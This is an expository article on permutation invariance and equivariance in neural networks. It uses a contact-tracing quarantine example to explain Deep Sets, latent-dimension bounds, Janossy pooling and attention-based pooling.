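# Permutation invariance and permutation equivariance in neural networks

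## What permutation invariance and permutation equivariance mean

Permutation invariance and permutation equivariance are properties that a function can have when its input is a collection with no meaningful order. A function is permutation invariant if reordering the input leaves the output unchanged. It is permutation equivariant if it returns one output for each item and reordering the items reorders the outputs in the same way. Both properties matter in machine learning because a neural network receives its input as a list, which has an order even when that order carries no information.

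Collections with no meaningful order are common. Zhang (2019), in *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks*, gives as examples the points returned by a self-driving car's laser scanner, the atoms of a molecule, and the kinds of fruit someone ate in the past week. The fruit has the same nutritional value in any order, while a sentence loses much of its meaning when its words are rearranged. Sometimes the order is unknown. The networks in *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* (2020) estimate how infectious a person is from that person's encounters, but for privacy they receive each day's encounters without their times.

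### Four contacts in a table

Suppose that an infected person has met four people, and that someone has estimated for each of them the probability of infection. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Cluster-Level Optimization of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, call such a group, exposed to the same infected person, a cluster. The computer holds the cluster as a table:

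| Row | Contact | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 0.6 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.1 |
| 3 | Cleo | 0.3 |
| 4 | Dan | 0.1 |

Each person is a member of the collection, and the numbers that describe a member are its features. This example has one feature, but a real table would have more columns, such as symptoms and test results.

A health office might want two things from this table. The first is the expected number of infections, 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is the same in any row order. The second is a decision about whom to quarantine. Suppose the office quarantines everyone whose probability is above one in six, a threshold that depends on how it weighs needless quarantine against missed infections. The answer is then the list (1, 0, 1, 0), where 1 means quarantine, so only Ana and Cleo stay at home.

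If a clerk re-enters the same people in the order Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben, the expected number is still 1.1, but the marks have to become (1, 1, 0, 0). If they stayed at (1, 0, 1, 0), the office would quarantine Cleo and Dan but not Ana, whose probability is 0.6. So "the order should not matter" means that the total stays the same in any order, while each mark moves with its person.

A permutation is a reordering of the members. Four members have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, and n members have n!. Ben and Dan have the same number, so the 24 orderings give only 12 different tables.

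The example of Ben and Dan also shows why "set" is a slightly inaccurate word for the collection. In mathematics, a set contains each element only once, so the set of these probabilities is {0.6, 0.1, 0.3}. This leaves out one person's probability and adds up to 1.0 instead of 1.1. A collection that ignores order but keeps repeats is called a multiset, and its total is the correct 1.1. As Zhang notes, most of the literature on neural networks uses "set" to mean "multiset".

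### Why an ordinary network depends on order

A neural network is a chain of layers. A standard layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. It usually repeats this with different weights to produce a list of outputs, which the next layer takes as its input. Training means running the network on examples whose right answers are known, measuring the error with a formula called the loss, and repeatedly changing every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a fully connected layer, each output depends on every input, with a separate weight for each input.

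That last feature causes the trouble. Take a single total with the weights (1, 2, 0, 1). On the table in its first order the layer computes

1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9.

Swap Ana and Ben, and it computes

1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.4.

The cluster has not changed, but the weights are tied to the rows, and Ana is now in the row that counts double. Cleo has a weight of zero in both cases only because she is in the third row.

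Swapping rows i and j changes the total by (wᵢ − wⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ the input in row i. In the example, this is (1 − 2)(0.1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The change is zero for all inputs only if the two weights are equal, so for every swap to leave the total unchanged, all the weights must be equal. If all the weights are 1, the layer computes the sum of the inputs, which is 1.1 in any order.

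In a network of several layers, however, later layers can in principle compensate for unequal weights in earlier ones, so a large enough fully connected network can learn to give the same answer for every ordering. But Zhang points out that learning this soon becomes infeasible as the collection grows, because a collection of n members has n! representations (3,628,800 for ten contacts) that must all lead to the same output.

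### The two definitions

Write x for the column of four probabilities. A permutation matrix P is a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column, and multiplying x by P reorders it. The order Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben corresponds to

```
       | 0 0 1 0 |   | 0.6 |   | 0.3 |   Cleo
P x =  | 1 0 0 0 | · | 0.1 | = | 0.6 |   Ana
       | 0 0 0 1 |   | 0.3 |   | 0.1 |   Dan
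       | 0 1 0 0 |   | 0.1 |   | 0.1 |   Ben
```

The 1 in the third place of the top row picks out the third contact and puts her first, and so on down. A function f is permutation invariant if

f(Px) = f(x)

for every permutation matrix P and every input x. A function f that returns one output per member is permutation equivariant if

f(Px) = P f(x)

for every P and every x. In words: reordering first and computing afterwards gives the same result as computing first and reordering afterwards. For the quarantine rule, the left side applies the threshold to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and gets (1, 1, 0, 0). The right side takes the old marks (1, 0, 1, 0), picks the third, first, fourth and second of them, and gets (1, 1, 0, 0) too.

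When members have several features, x becomes a table X with one row per member, and PX reorders whole rows. Papers write the same two properties in different ways. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) states them without matrices, as rules about the positions of the members. Zhang stores members as columns and so writes P on the right, which makes equivariance f(XP) = f(X)P.

Only the rows may be reordered. Swapping the symptoms column with the test results column is also a permutation, but a network that treated those columns as interchangeable would be useless. *PiNet* (2019), which proposes a network for classifying graphs, defines invariance to row permutations and invariance to column permutations separately. From here on, the rows are always the members.

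To check a property "for every P", it is enough to check the n − 1 swaps of neighbouring rows, because a series of such swaps can produce any ordering. Four contacts therefore need 3 checks instead of 24, and ten need 9 instead of millions. There is no such shortcut for "for every x". A network that passes on a thousand tables may fail on the next one, so a guarantee has to come from how the network works, not from testing.

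Invariance can also be described in terms of sets. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) treats two tables X and X′ as the same set if X = PX′ for some permutation matrix P. An invariant function is then one that has the same value for every ordering of a set. Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *On permutation-invariant neural networks*, noting that a function of ordered lists is a function of sets if and only if it is permutation invariant.

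Some authors count invariance as a special case of equivariance. *The general theory of permutation equivarant neural networks* (2020) defines equivariance to mean that input and output each change in their own prescribed way under a permutation, and the output's prescribed change may be no change at all. This definition is correct and convenient for general proofs. For someone building a network, though, it is worth keeping two words, because a total stays the same when the inputs are reordered, while a list of marks is reordered with them.

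Neither definition concerns the size of the collection. Kimura and colleagues also want a network for sets to handle members being added or removed, which is a sensible but separate requirement. For example, a function that averages exactly four numbers is invariant but undefined for five. Clusters vary in size (Peng and colleagues simulate clusters of 2 to 40 people), so programs usually pad the smaller tables with rows of zeros to make them all the same length. Padding the four contacts to 40 rows leaves the sum at 1.1 but lowers the average from 0.275 to 0.0275, unless the program divides by the number of real members. Both versions of the average are invariant, so invariance doesn't rule out this error.

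### What happens when layers follow one another

A network is a chain of functions, so one needs to know whether the properties survive when one function feeds another. They do, and the proofs are one line each. Let f and g both be equivariant. Then

g(f(Px)) = g(P f(x)) = P g(f(x)).

The first step uses the equivariance of f and the second that of g. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) gives this argument for layers of a neural network, and it extends to a chain of any length. If an invariant function h follows instead, then

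h(f(Px)) = h(P f(x)) = h(f(x)),

so the whole chain is invariant. With the four contacts: let f subtract the group average, 0.275, from each probability, which gives (0.325, −0.175, 0.025, −0.175). Let g mark the positive entries, (1, 0, 1, 0), and let h count the marks. The count is 2. Starting from any other row order, the differences and the marks arrive in that order and the count is again 2.

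Any function can follow an invariant step, including an ordinary fully connected network. The result stays invariant because the information about order is already gone. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) rely on this in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, where they put no constraint on the last stage of their networks.

The step cannot be undone, so no later layer can work out from the number 1.1 alone that Ana is the one to worry about. This is why most networks for sets and graphs use equivariant inner layers, which keep one row per member, and collapse the rows with a sum or similar operation only at the end, if the task needs a single answer. If the task needs one answer per member, the network must either skip the collapse or carry the members' own rows alongside the result.

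### Cases that are easy to get wrong

The shape of a function's output does not reliably indicate whether the function is permutation invariant or permutation equivariant. The table below lists the outputs of six functions applied to the four contacts in both orders.

| Output | Order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Order Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number infected | 1.1 | 1.1 | invariant |
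| Probabilities sorted from high to low | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | invariant |
| Quarantine marks | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | equivariant |
| Mark on the most probable case | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | equivariant if there is no tie |
| Row number of the most probable case | 1 | 2 | neither |
| Share of the expected infections | (0.55, 0.09, 0.27, 0.09) | (0.27, 0.55, 0.09, 0.09) | equivariant |

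The sorted list of probabilities is permutation invariant, even though it has four entries, one for each contact. Its first entry is the highest probability, whichever contact that belongs to, so moving Ana to another position in the input doesn't change it. A list of ranks is permutation equivariant, because each rank moves with its item. In an example from Wagstaff and colleagues, the alphabetical ranks of (bat, cat, ant) are (2, 3, 1). If the words are reordered as (ant, bat, cat), the ranks become (1, 2, 3).

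Confusing invariance with equivariance can cause a programming error. Suppose a program sorts the contacts by risk, applies the threshold to the sorted list, obtains (1, 1, 0, 0), and writes these marks to the rows in their original order. It then quarantines Ana and Ben and releases Cleo. The program must undo the sort before assigning the marks, which makes the whole procedure equivariant.

A network that looks for the contact most likely to be infected could return three different outputs. The highest probability, 0.6, is invariant. A one-hot list, with a 1 for that contact and a 0 for everyone else, is equivariant. The contact's row number is neither, because it changes from 1 in the first order to 2 in the second, and a single number has no rows to reorder.

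The one-hot mark is equivariant only when there are no ties. If the mark goes to the least probable case, for example, Ben and Dan tie at 0.1. A program has to choose one of them, and a common convention, which *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) adopts, is to take the smallest row number. The choice then depends on who was entered in the table first. An equivariant function cannot make this choice, because it must give identical members identical outputs.

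Each output of an equivariant function can depend on the other members as well as its own, but not on the order of the others. For example, the shares of the expected infections are equivariant. Ana's share is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. If a new test raises Cleo's probability to 0.9, the total rises to 1.7 and Ana's share drops to about 0.35, although Ana's own probability is still 0.6.

This can be made exact. Take a permutation that leaves Ana in the first row and shuffles everyone else. By the definition her output stays the same, so it cannot depend on how the others stand. Then take the permutation that swaps Ana with Ben. Ben's row now produces what Ana's row produced before, so the same calculation must serve both rows. An equivariant function therefore always has the form

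output for member i = φ(xᵢ, the multiset of all the other members),

with one function φ for all members. The converse holds too. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, a short survey of networks for graphs, builds layers on this converse: if φ ignores the order of a member's neighbours, the layer as a whole is equivariant.

For infections, this dependence is the reason to look at a whole cluster. Some infected people pass the disease on far more readily than others, so symptoms in Ben are a sign that the person who exposed them all was highly infectious, which makes it more likely that Ana is infected too. For each contact in turn, Peng and colleagues give their network that contact's own record together with counts for the whole cluster. They describe this input as permutation invariant and the resulting behaviour as permutation equivariant. As in the formula above, each contact's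 input ignores the order of the others, so reordering the contacts reorders the decisions in the same way.

Some information describes pairs of members. Suppose Ana and Cleo live together. A table A with four rows and four columns can record this, with a 1 where the row and column belong to people who share a home and a 0 elsewhere, so there is a 1 in row 1, column 3 and another in row 3, column 1. Reordering the people means reordering both the rows and the columns, which is written PAPᵀ, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. In the order Cleo, Ana, Dan, Ben, the two 1s are in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1, so the table still shows Cleo living with Ana. If a program reorders only the rows, the top row becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and the table wrongly shows Cleo living with herself and Ana living with Dan.

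With such a table, the definitions become f(PX, PAPᵀ) = f(X, A) for invariance and f(PX, PAPᵀ) = P f(X, A) for equivariance. The number of shared homes is invariant, and the list of how many housemates each contact has, (1, 0, 1, 0), is equivariant. If the output is itself a table of pairs, such as a guess at which contacts have met one another, its rows and columns must be reordered together: f(PAPᵀ) = P f(A) Pᵀ. Bahi (2026) therefore concludes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that one cannot run an image network over the table of pairs, because such a network relies on neighbouring pixels being related, and neighbouring rows of this table need not be.

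**Outputs that match no input.** An object detection network takes a photograph and returns a collection of objects with their positions. The objects have no natural order, and no input rows correspond to them, so neither formula describes the situation directly. Order can still matter in training, if the loss compares the output with the target place by place. Suppose each object is a single number, the network returns (1, 4), and the target is stored as (4, 1). The network has found both objects, but the squared error is 9 + 9 = 18, so training pushes the weights away from a correct answer.

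The remedy is a loss that ignores the order of both the predictions and the targets, and Zhang describes two. The Chamfer loss pairs every prediction with the nearest target and every target with the nearest prediction, then adds up the errors. It is quick to compute but ignores how many times a value repeats, so the loss between (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 2) is zero. The Hungarian loss uses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total error, which accounts for repeats, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of objects.

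Quarantine decisions don't need an order-ignoring loss. Each contact's prediction and true state are in the same row, so reordering the contacts moves both together and leaves the sum of the row-by-row errors unchanged. Order-ignoring losses are for outputs whose order is unrelated to the order of the correct answers.

### Which property a task needs

A task calls for invariance if it needs one answer for the whole group, and for equivariance if it needs one for each member. Bahi makes this the first check on whether an architecture suits a problem. Predicting a molecule's solubility calls for invariance, because a molecule has one solubility however its atoms are numbered. In a network of interacting proteins, each protein has its own function, and Veličković uses this as the standard case of an equivariant output.

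A task calls for invariance if its output is one value for the whole group, and for equivariance if its output is one value for each member. The same table of people can serve both kinds of task. An office could use it to decide how many test kits to send to a cluster, which is an invariant task, or to mark which people should get them, which is an equivariant one. In an equivariant task, each member's output can still depend on the rest of the group. Zaheer and colleagues use measurements of whole galaxy clusters to estimate how far away each galaxy is. The other galaxies improve each estimate, but the task is equivariant because every galaxy gets its own estimate, and reordering the galaxies must reorder the estimates in the same way.

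A question that begins with "which" can call for an equivariant output even when its single answer makes an invariant one seem right. For "Which contact should we call first?", the answer is one of the rows in the table, so the network has to return a score for each contact, and reordering the rows has to reorder the scores in the same way. The office then calls the contact with the highest score.

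## Networks whose output cannot depend on order

When a task needs one answer for the whole group, a network can encode each member separately, add up the codes, and compute the answer from the total. Zaheer and colleagues named this form Deep Sets. In symbols,

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)).

The encoder φ turns each member's features into a vector, and the decoder ρ turns the sum of these vectors into the output. Both are ordinary networks, trained together. The length of the summed vector is called the latent dimension. The network is invariant whatever its weights are, because every member goes through the same φ and a sum is the same in any order.

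Many functions that don't look like sums fit this form. Suppose the health office wants the probability that at least one of the four contacts is infected, and assume for simplicity that the infections are independent. The answer is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.77. Using φ(p) = log(1 − p) turns the product into a sum, about −1.48, and ρ(s) = 1 − eˢ turns that sum back into 0.77. The latent dimension is one because φ outputs a single number.

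### The Deep Sets theorem

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form if the possible members are countable, meaning they can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Probabilities rounded to two decimals are countable, and so are all fractions, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not.

The proof gives each possible member a code, chosen so that the sum of a set's codes identifies the set. The c-th possible member gets the code 4⁻ᶜ, which in base 4 is a 1 in the c-th place after the point. A set containing only members 2 and 5 then has the sum 0.01001 in base 4, and no other set has that sum. The decoder can therefore map each sum to the value of f on the corresponding set. A single number is enough to identify the set, however large it is.

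The code fails when members repeat, because four copies of member 2 have the same total as one copy of member 1. In *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) fixed this by giving each possible member its own prime p and the code −log p, so the total determines the product of the primes. If 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 get the primes 2, 3 and 5, the four contacts have the product 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60, which has no other factorisation into primes.

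No real network can use these encodings. Standard 64-bit numbers hold about 16 decimal digits. If a set contains member 1, adding member 28 or any later one leaves the stored total unchanged, so the decoder gets the same input either way. Wagstaff and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme case, in which the members are small greyscale images. There are so many possible images that adding one can change the total by as little as one part in 4 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

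The encoding is also discontinuous, so more digits would not solve the problem. Neural networks with the usual activation functions compute only continuous functions, for which a small enough change in input causes only a small change in output. The 2019 paper proves that some functions on sets of fractions force a one-number code to jump at every point. One such function is the least upper bound of a set, which for a finite set is its maximum. No fraction q can have the code zero, because adding q to the set {q − 1} would then raise the maximum without changing the total. Infinite sets must also have finite totals, so only finitely many fractions near q can have codes above any given size. Some fractions arbitrarily close to q therefore have codes near zero, while the code of q itself is not near zero, so the code jumps at q.

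### How long the summed vector must be

The useful version of the theorem requires φ and ρ to be continuous, and then the latent dimension matters. Take two members, each a single number, and let φ(x) = (x, x²). The set {3, 5} gives the codes (3, 9) and (5, 25), which add up to (8, 34). Write s for the first sum and q for the second. The maximum is

(s + √(2q − s²)) / 2 = (8 + √(68 − 64)) / 2 = 5.

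The formula works because 2q − s² is the square of the difference between the two members. With a minus sign in front of the root, the formula gives 3, the other member. The total therefore determines the whole set, so ρ can compute any function of the set. With φ(x) = x alone, {3, 5}, {4, 4} and {1, 7} would all have the total 8.

The sum and the sum of squares are not enough to determine a set of three numbers. For example, {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} both have the sum 12 and the sum of squares 62, although their maxima differ. Their sums of cubes are different, at 342 and 378. In general, the first M power sums determine M numbers, because they fix the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are those numbers. The roots also change continuously with the coefficients.

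Zaheer and colleagues used M + 1 dimensions, including one for x⁰, which counts the members. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that M dimensions suffice, also for sets of any size up to M, and that fewer do not suffice in general. Their example is again the maximum. If the total always determines the maximum for sets of every size up to M, then two sets of the same size with equal totals have equal maxima. Removing the maximum from each set subtracts the same code from both totals, so the remaining totals are equal, and so are the next-highest members. Repeating this down to the last member shows that the two sets are equal, so different sets of the same size must have different totals. This is impossible with fewer than M dimensions, because the lists of M numbers in rising order fill an M-dimensional region, and a continuous function from that region into fewer dimensions must send two points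 to the same place.

This argument applies to exact computation, but a network only needs to approximate the function. One dimension is enough to approximate the maximum of M numbers, using φ(x) = eᵃˣ and ρ(t) = log(t)/a, with an error of at most log(M)/a. For {3, 5}, this gives 5.13 when a = 1 and 5.0008 when a = 3.

Other functions allow no such approximation. One example is the gap between the larger and smaller of two members between 0 and 1, which is, up to scale, the function that Wagstaff and colleagues use for M = 2. For any continuous one-dimensional code φ, there is an x between 0 and 1 at which φ(x) is halfway between φ(0) and φ(1). The inputs {0, 1} and {x, x} then have the same total, although their gaps are 1 and 0. The decoder must give the same answer for both, so it is off by at least ½ on one of them, which is the largest error that a constant guess of ½ can make.

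The 2021 paper extends this to every M. The hard function sorts the members from high to low and alternately adds and subtracts them. With M − 1 dimensions, Deep Sets has a worst-case error on this function no lower than that of the best constant guess. The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology, by which any continuous map from a sphere to a flat space of the same dimension sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. Because both the function and the network are continuous, a large error at one input means large errors in a region around it.

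No fixed latent dimension is therefore enough for sets of every size. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) considers sets with no size limit and finds that the standard architectures are either discontinuous or not universal, where a universal architecture can approximate every continuous invariant function arbitrarily closely. A mild modification of Deep Sets is both continuous and universal.

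### What the bound means for someone building a network

The latent dimension should depend on the largest set the network will have to handle. For clusters of up to 40 contacts with one feature each, 40 dimensions require little computation. For a laser scan with thousands of points, the same rule requires a lot of computation.

Some tasks need a width smaller than M. The sum and the mean, for example, need only one or two dimensions at any set size. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ and ρ exist, but not that training will find them, so a network with a width well above M may train better.

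Wagstaff and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training Deep Sets networks to predict the median of a set, with 500 runs for each of many combinations of set size M and latent dimension. The error fell as the latent dimension grew, but only up to a critical point. This point rose roughly in proportion to the set size, as the theory suggests, but stayed below M, probably because the numbers came from a few fixed distributions (uniform, Gaussian or gamma). A network could therefore estimate the median from a rough description of the sample without recovering every member. Real data usually have similar regularities, which a worst-case bound does not reflect.

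### Members with many features

Real members have several features, but the power sums above take only one number per member. Computing them separately for each feature can give different sets the same result. Suppose each contact has a 1 or 0 for fever and a 1 or 0 for a positive test. In one cluster of two contacts, one has only the fever and the other has only the positive test, so the set is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}. In another, one contact has both and the other has neither, so the set is {(1, 1), (0, 0)}. Each feature has one 1 and one 0 in both clusters, so the separate power sums are identical, although the second cluster contains someone who is very probably infected.

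One repair is to add products of features, such as fever × test, which sums to 0 in the first cluster and 1 in the second. Including every product that could be needed makes the latent dimension grow very rapidly. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* instead takes weighted mixtures of the features and applies powers or exponentials to each mixture. The mixture fever + test gives {1, 1} for the first cluster and {2, 0} for the second, so the sums of squares are 2 and 4. The number of mixtures needed grows only polynomially with the number of members and features.

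By contrast, Zweig and Bruna had shown earlier that some functions need a latent dimension exponential in the smaller of the number of features and the square root of the number of members. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) takes this as a sign that Deep Sets may be inherently inefficient for such data. But the exponential bound holds only for networks restricted to complex analytic activation functions, which excludes the common one that replaces negative totals with zero.

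Tabaghi and Wang (2023), in *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors*, reduced the required latent dimension to 2dn for n members with d features. They first prove this for multisets in which a single continuous function gives distinct members different labels, as is possible when the features are rational. They then extend the result to all multisets by continuity, since every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The extension is less secure, because if two different multisets of real vectors had the same encoded sum, no continuous decoder could separate them, however well it worked on nearby rational multisets.

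The latest bounds are from *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, May 2026), which proved that Deep Sets needs at least d(n − 1) dimensions. This is the first lower bound that grows with the number of features. The proof confines each member to its own small box, so that a member's position identifies it. An invariant function can then imitate any function of an ordered list, and the bound follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem. For the upper bound, the paper cites Dym and Gortler's 2dn + 1, which Tabaghi and Wang read as covering almost all inputs rather than all of them.

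For 40 contacts with ten features each, the formulas give:

| Result | Latent dimension | Value for n = 40, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: all products of features | (n + d)! / (n! d!) − 1 | about 10.3 billion |
| Sufficient: mixtures with powers | below n⁵d² | about 10.2 billion |
| Sufficient: mixtures with exponentials | n⁴d² | 256 million |
| Sufficient: Dym and Gortler | 2nd + 1 | 801 |
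| Sufficient: Tabaghi and Wang | 2nd | 800 |
| Necessary: Sved and colleagues | d(n − 1) | 390 |

The first two rows are almost equal here by coincidence. With twenty features, the first rises to about 4 million billion and the second to 41 billion. If the upper bounds near 800 hold for all inputs, the true requirement is known to within a factor of about two. None of these results limits the size of the decoder, which may have to be very large.

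### From all orderings to single members

Deep Sets lies at one end of a family of methods called Janossy pooling, which Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2019. Janossy pooling runs an ordinary, order-dependent network on every ordering of the members and averages the results. Reordering the input only changes the sequence in which the same runs happen, so the average is invariant. The single layer with weights (1, 2, 0, 1) from the previous section gave 0.9 for the four contacts in one order and 1.4 in another. Its average over all 24 orderings is 1.1, the plain sum, because each weight multiplies each contact equally often and the weights average 1.

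Averaging over all n! orderings is impractical beyond about ten members, so people use methods that need fewer runs. One is to average over a random sample of orderings. The result is only approximately invariant, with a remaining variance close to σ²/p, where σ² is the variance between single orderings and p is the number of samples. Sixteen orderings therefore cut the typical deviation to a quarter of that for a single ordering. Murphy and colleagues got good results even with p = 1, and it is possible to train with a single ordering and use more when making predictions.

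A program can sort the members into a standard order and pass the list to an ordinary network, which then needs to run only once. The alternating function that a narrow Deep Sets network fails on is easy to compute after sorting. The choice of order matters, however. A network can easily find the maximum of numbers sorted by value, but has difficulty if they are sorted alphabetically by their English names. A program can learn a score to sort by, but small changes in the scores usually leave the ranking unchanged, so training gets no signal about how to improve them. If Ben and Dan tie on the sorting feature but differ on others, their order in the sorted list may still depend on the original table, and so may the output.

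Another option is to run the network on small groups of k members and add up the results. With k = 1 this is Deep Sets. With k = 2 the encoder takes every ordered pair, so it can directly detect that two contacts fell ill on the same day. Deep Sets can in principle also detect this, since a long enough sum vector retains all the information in the set, but the decoder has to learn to extract the match from that vector. Self-attention, a layer that updates each member with a weighted sum over all members, is close to the k = 2 case because it computes a weight for every pair.

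| Method | Work for 40 members | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| All orderings | 40!, about 8 × 10⁴⁷ runs | exact |
| Sampled orderings | p runs | approximate |
| Sorting | one sort and one run | exact if there are no ties |
| Triples (k = 3) | 59,280 runs | exact |
| Pairs (k = 2) | 1,560 runs | exact |
| Self-attention | 1,600 weights | exact |
| Deep Sets (k = 1) | 40 runs | exact |

A run on a full ordering processes all 40 members, while a run in Deep Sets processes one.

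Larger groups should reduce the latent dimension needed, though nobody knows by how much. At k = n, one dimension is enough because the encoder can compute the answer itself. For any smaller k, the Deep Sets width still suffices because the encoder can ignore all but one member of each group. Sved and colleagues proved the first lower bound for k above 1 that rises with the number of members n and features d, roughly as the k-th root of d(n − k). For pairs among the 40 contacts with ten features, the bound is 10, while about 800 dimensions are known to suffice. They attribute part of the gap to their method of proof.

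### Attention-based pooling

The sum, the mean and the maximum are fixed rules for combining codes. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the network learn how much each member should count. Its pooling step contains a learned vector, the seed. The network scores each member by multiplying the seed and the member's code entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the codes. The weights depend on the members' features and not on their rows, so each member keeps its weight when the rows are reordered, and the output is invariant.

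Suppose each contact's code is just the probability of infection, and the seed multiplies it by 10. The scores are 6, 1, 3 and 1. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives Ana a weight of 0.94, Cleo 0.05, and Ben and Dan less than 0.01 each. The weighted sum is 0.58, near the maximum of 0.6. With a multiplier of 0, each weight would be a quarter and the result would be the mean, 0.275. Training can set the multiplier to give any result between these two.

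The full network applies self-attention to the members before pooling, which takes n² comparisons per layer, or a million for 1,000 members. To reduce this number, Lee and colleagues add a small number m of learned vectors. These vectors first attend to all the members, and the members then attend to the vectors instead of to one another. With m = 20, a layer needs only 40,000 comparisons for the same 1,000 members. The pooling step can also use several seeds when the task needs several related outputs, such as the centres of several groups of points.

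In one test, networks had to find the largest number in a set. The average error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling, 0.21 with the Set Transformer and 0.14 with maximum pooling, which takes the maximum directly. Summing a single feature per element can approximate the maximum as closely as one likes, but the network with sum pooling did not learn to do this. The Set Transformer, which uses attention, came close to maximum pooling without having that operation built in.

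### Learned pooling with quasi-arithmetic networks

Tokar and Sanner (2026), in *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks*, make the pooling rule itself trainable. They start from the Kolmogorov mean, which applies an invertible function ψ to each number, takes the ordinary mean, and undoes ψ. If ψ leaves numbers unchanged, this is the ordinary mean, and if ψ is the logarithm, it is the geometric mean. With ψ(x) = eʷˣ it approaches the maximum as w grows. For the four contacts it gives 0.47 at w = 10 and 0.59 at w = 100. Tokar and Sanner replace ψ with an invertible neural network, so that

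f(X) = ρ( ψ⁻¹( (ψ(φ(x₁)) + … + ψ(φ(xₙ))) / n ) ).

They call the version that encodes single members QUANN-1, and the version that encodes pairs through attention QUANN-2.

Merging ψ into the encoder and ψ⁻¹ into the decoder gives an ordinary Deep Sets network with a mean, so the new form covers no new functions if the encoder and decoder are free. Tokar and Sanner acknowledge this equivalence. They answer that ψ links the encoder and decoder, which should make training easier, and that it does add flexibility when the encoder is fixed in advance. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

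They compared it with several earlier networks, including PointNet, which is Deep Sets with a maximum instead of a sum. In the digit tasks, the input is a set of handwritten digit images, and the network learns only from a number computed from the whole set.

| Task | Deep Sets | PointNet | Set Transformer | QUANN-1 | QUANN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest digit (error) | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.099 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
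| Variance of the digits (error) | 1.747 | 2.143 | 2.284 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Sum of the digits (error) | 5.924 | 18.740 | 4.090 | 4.066 | 2.861 |
| Sum of the digits, encoder fixed in advance (error) | 15.241 | 83.217 | 4.725 | 3.074 | 2.535 |
| Alphabets present among 5 to 10 characters (accuracy) | 0.579 | 0.566 | 0.525 | 0.734 | 0.723 |
| Object type from at least 1,024 points (accuracy) | 0.645 | 0.791 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.782 |
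| Energy level of a molecule (error) | 179.4 | 153.4 | 166.0 | 160.3 | 104.8 |

The clearest difference appears with the fixed encoder, which Tokar and Sanner trained to recognise single digits and then froze, so its codes were not trained for addition. Deep Sets' error on the sum more than doubled, while the QUANN errors fell. On three-dimensional objects, PointNet and FSPool, a network that sorts each feature before pooling, did better than both QUANN versions. Tokar and Sanner attribute this to the importance of extreme points for recognising a shape, which PointNet and FSPool are both designed to pick out.

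To test whether ψ was responsible for the gains, they also trained QUANN-1 without it on ten synthetic tasks. The full network had the lower error on nine, by margins ranging from 0.99 against 1.01 on the quadratic mean to 74 against 132 on the variance. They also tried a network without ψ but with extra layers to match the full network's number of weights. It did worse than the smaller network without ψ on eight of the ten tasks, which suggests that it was harder to train, so it is a weak control.

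Because a mean carries no information about the number of members in a set, the method's worst-case error on a sum grows in proportion to the set's size. This remains a problem for sets of widely varying size, despite the good results on digit sums. Tokar and Sanner recommend a plain sum when the target is additive, and a fixed pooling rule when data are scarce, because a trainable one may overfit.

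## Networks whose outputs move with their inputs

A health office that wants a quarantine decision for each contact in a cluster needs a permutation-equivariant network, because a network that pools the cluster into one vector and returns a single answer does not give a separate output for each contact. The definition of equivariance determines most of the equivariant network's design.

### One function for all members

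Call the table X, its rows x₁ to xₙ, and the output for row i fᵢ(X). As the example of Ana and Ben showed, reordering everyone else cannot change a member's output, and swapping two members must swap their outputs. The equivariant functions are therefore exactly those of the form

fᵢ(X) = g(xᵢ, {all xⱼ with j ≠ i}),

where the braces stand for a multiset and the same g serves every row. Sannai, Takai and Cordonnier (2024), in *Decomposition of Equivariant Maps via Invariant Maps*, prove the equivalence this way and extend it to other symmetries, such as rotations.

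For the share of expected infections, g(x, R) is x divided by the sum of x and all members of R. For a rank, g(x, R) is one plus the number of members of R greater than x.

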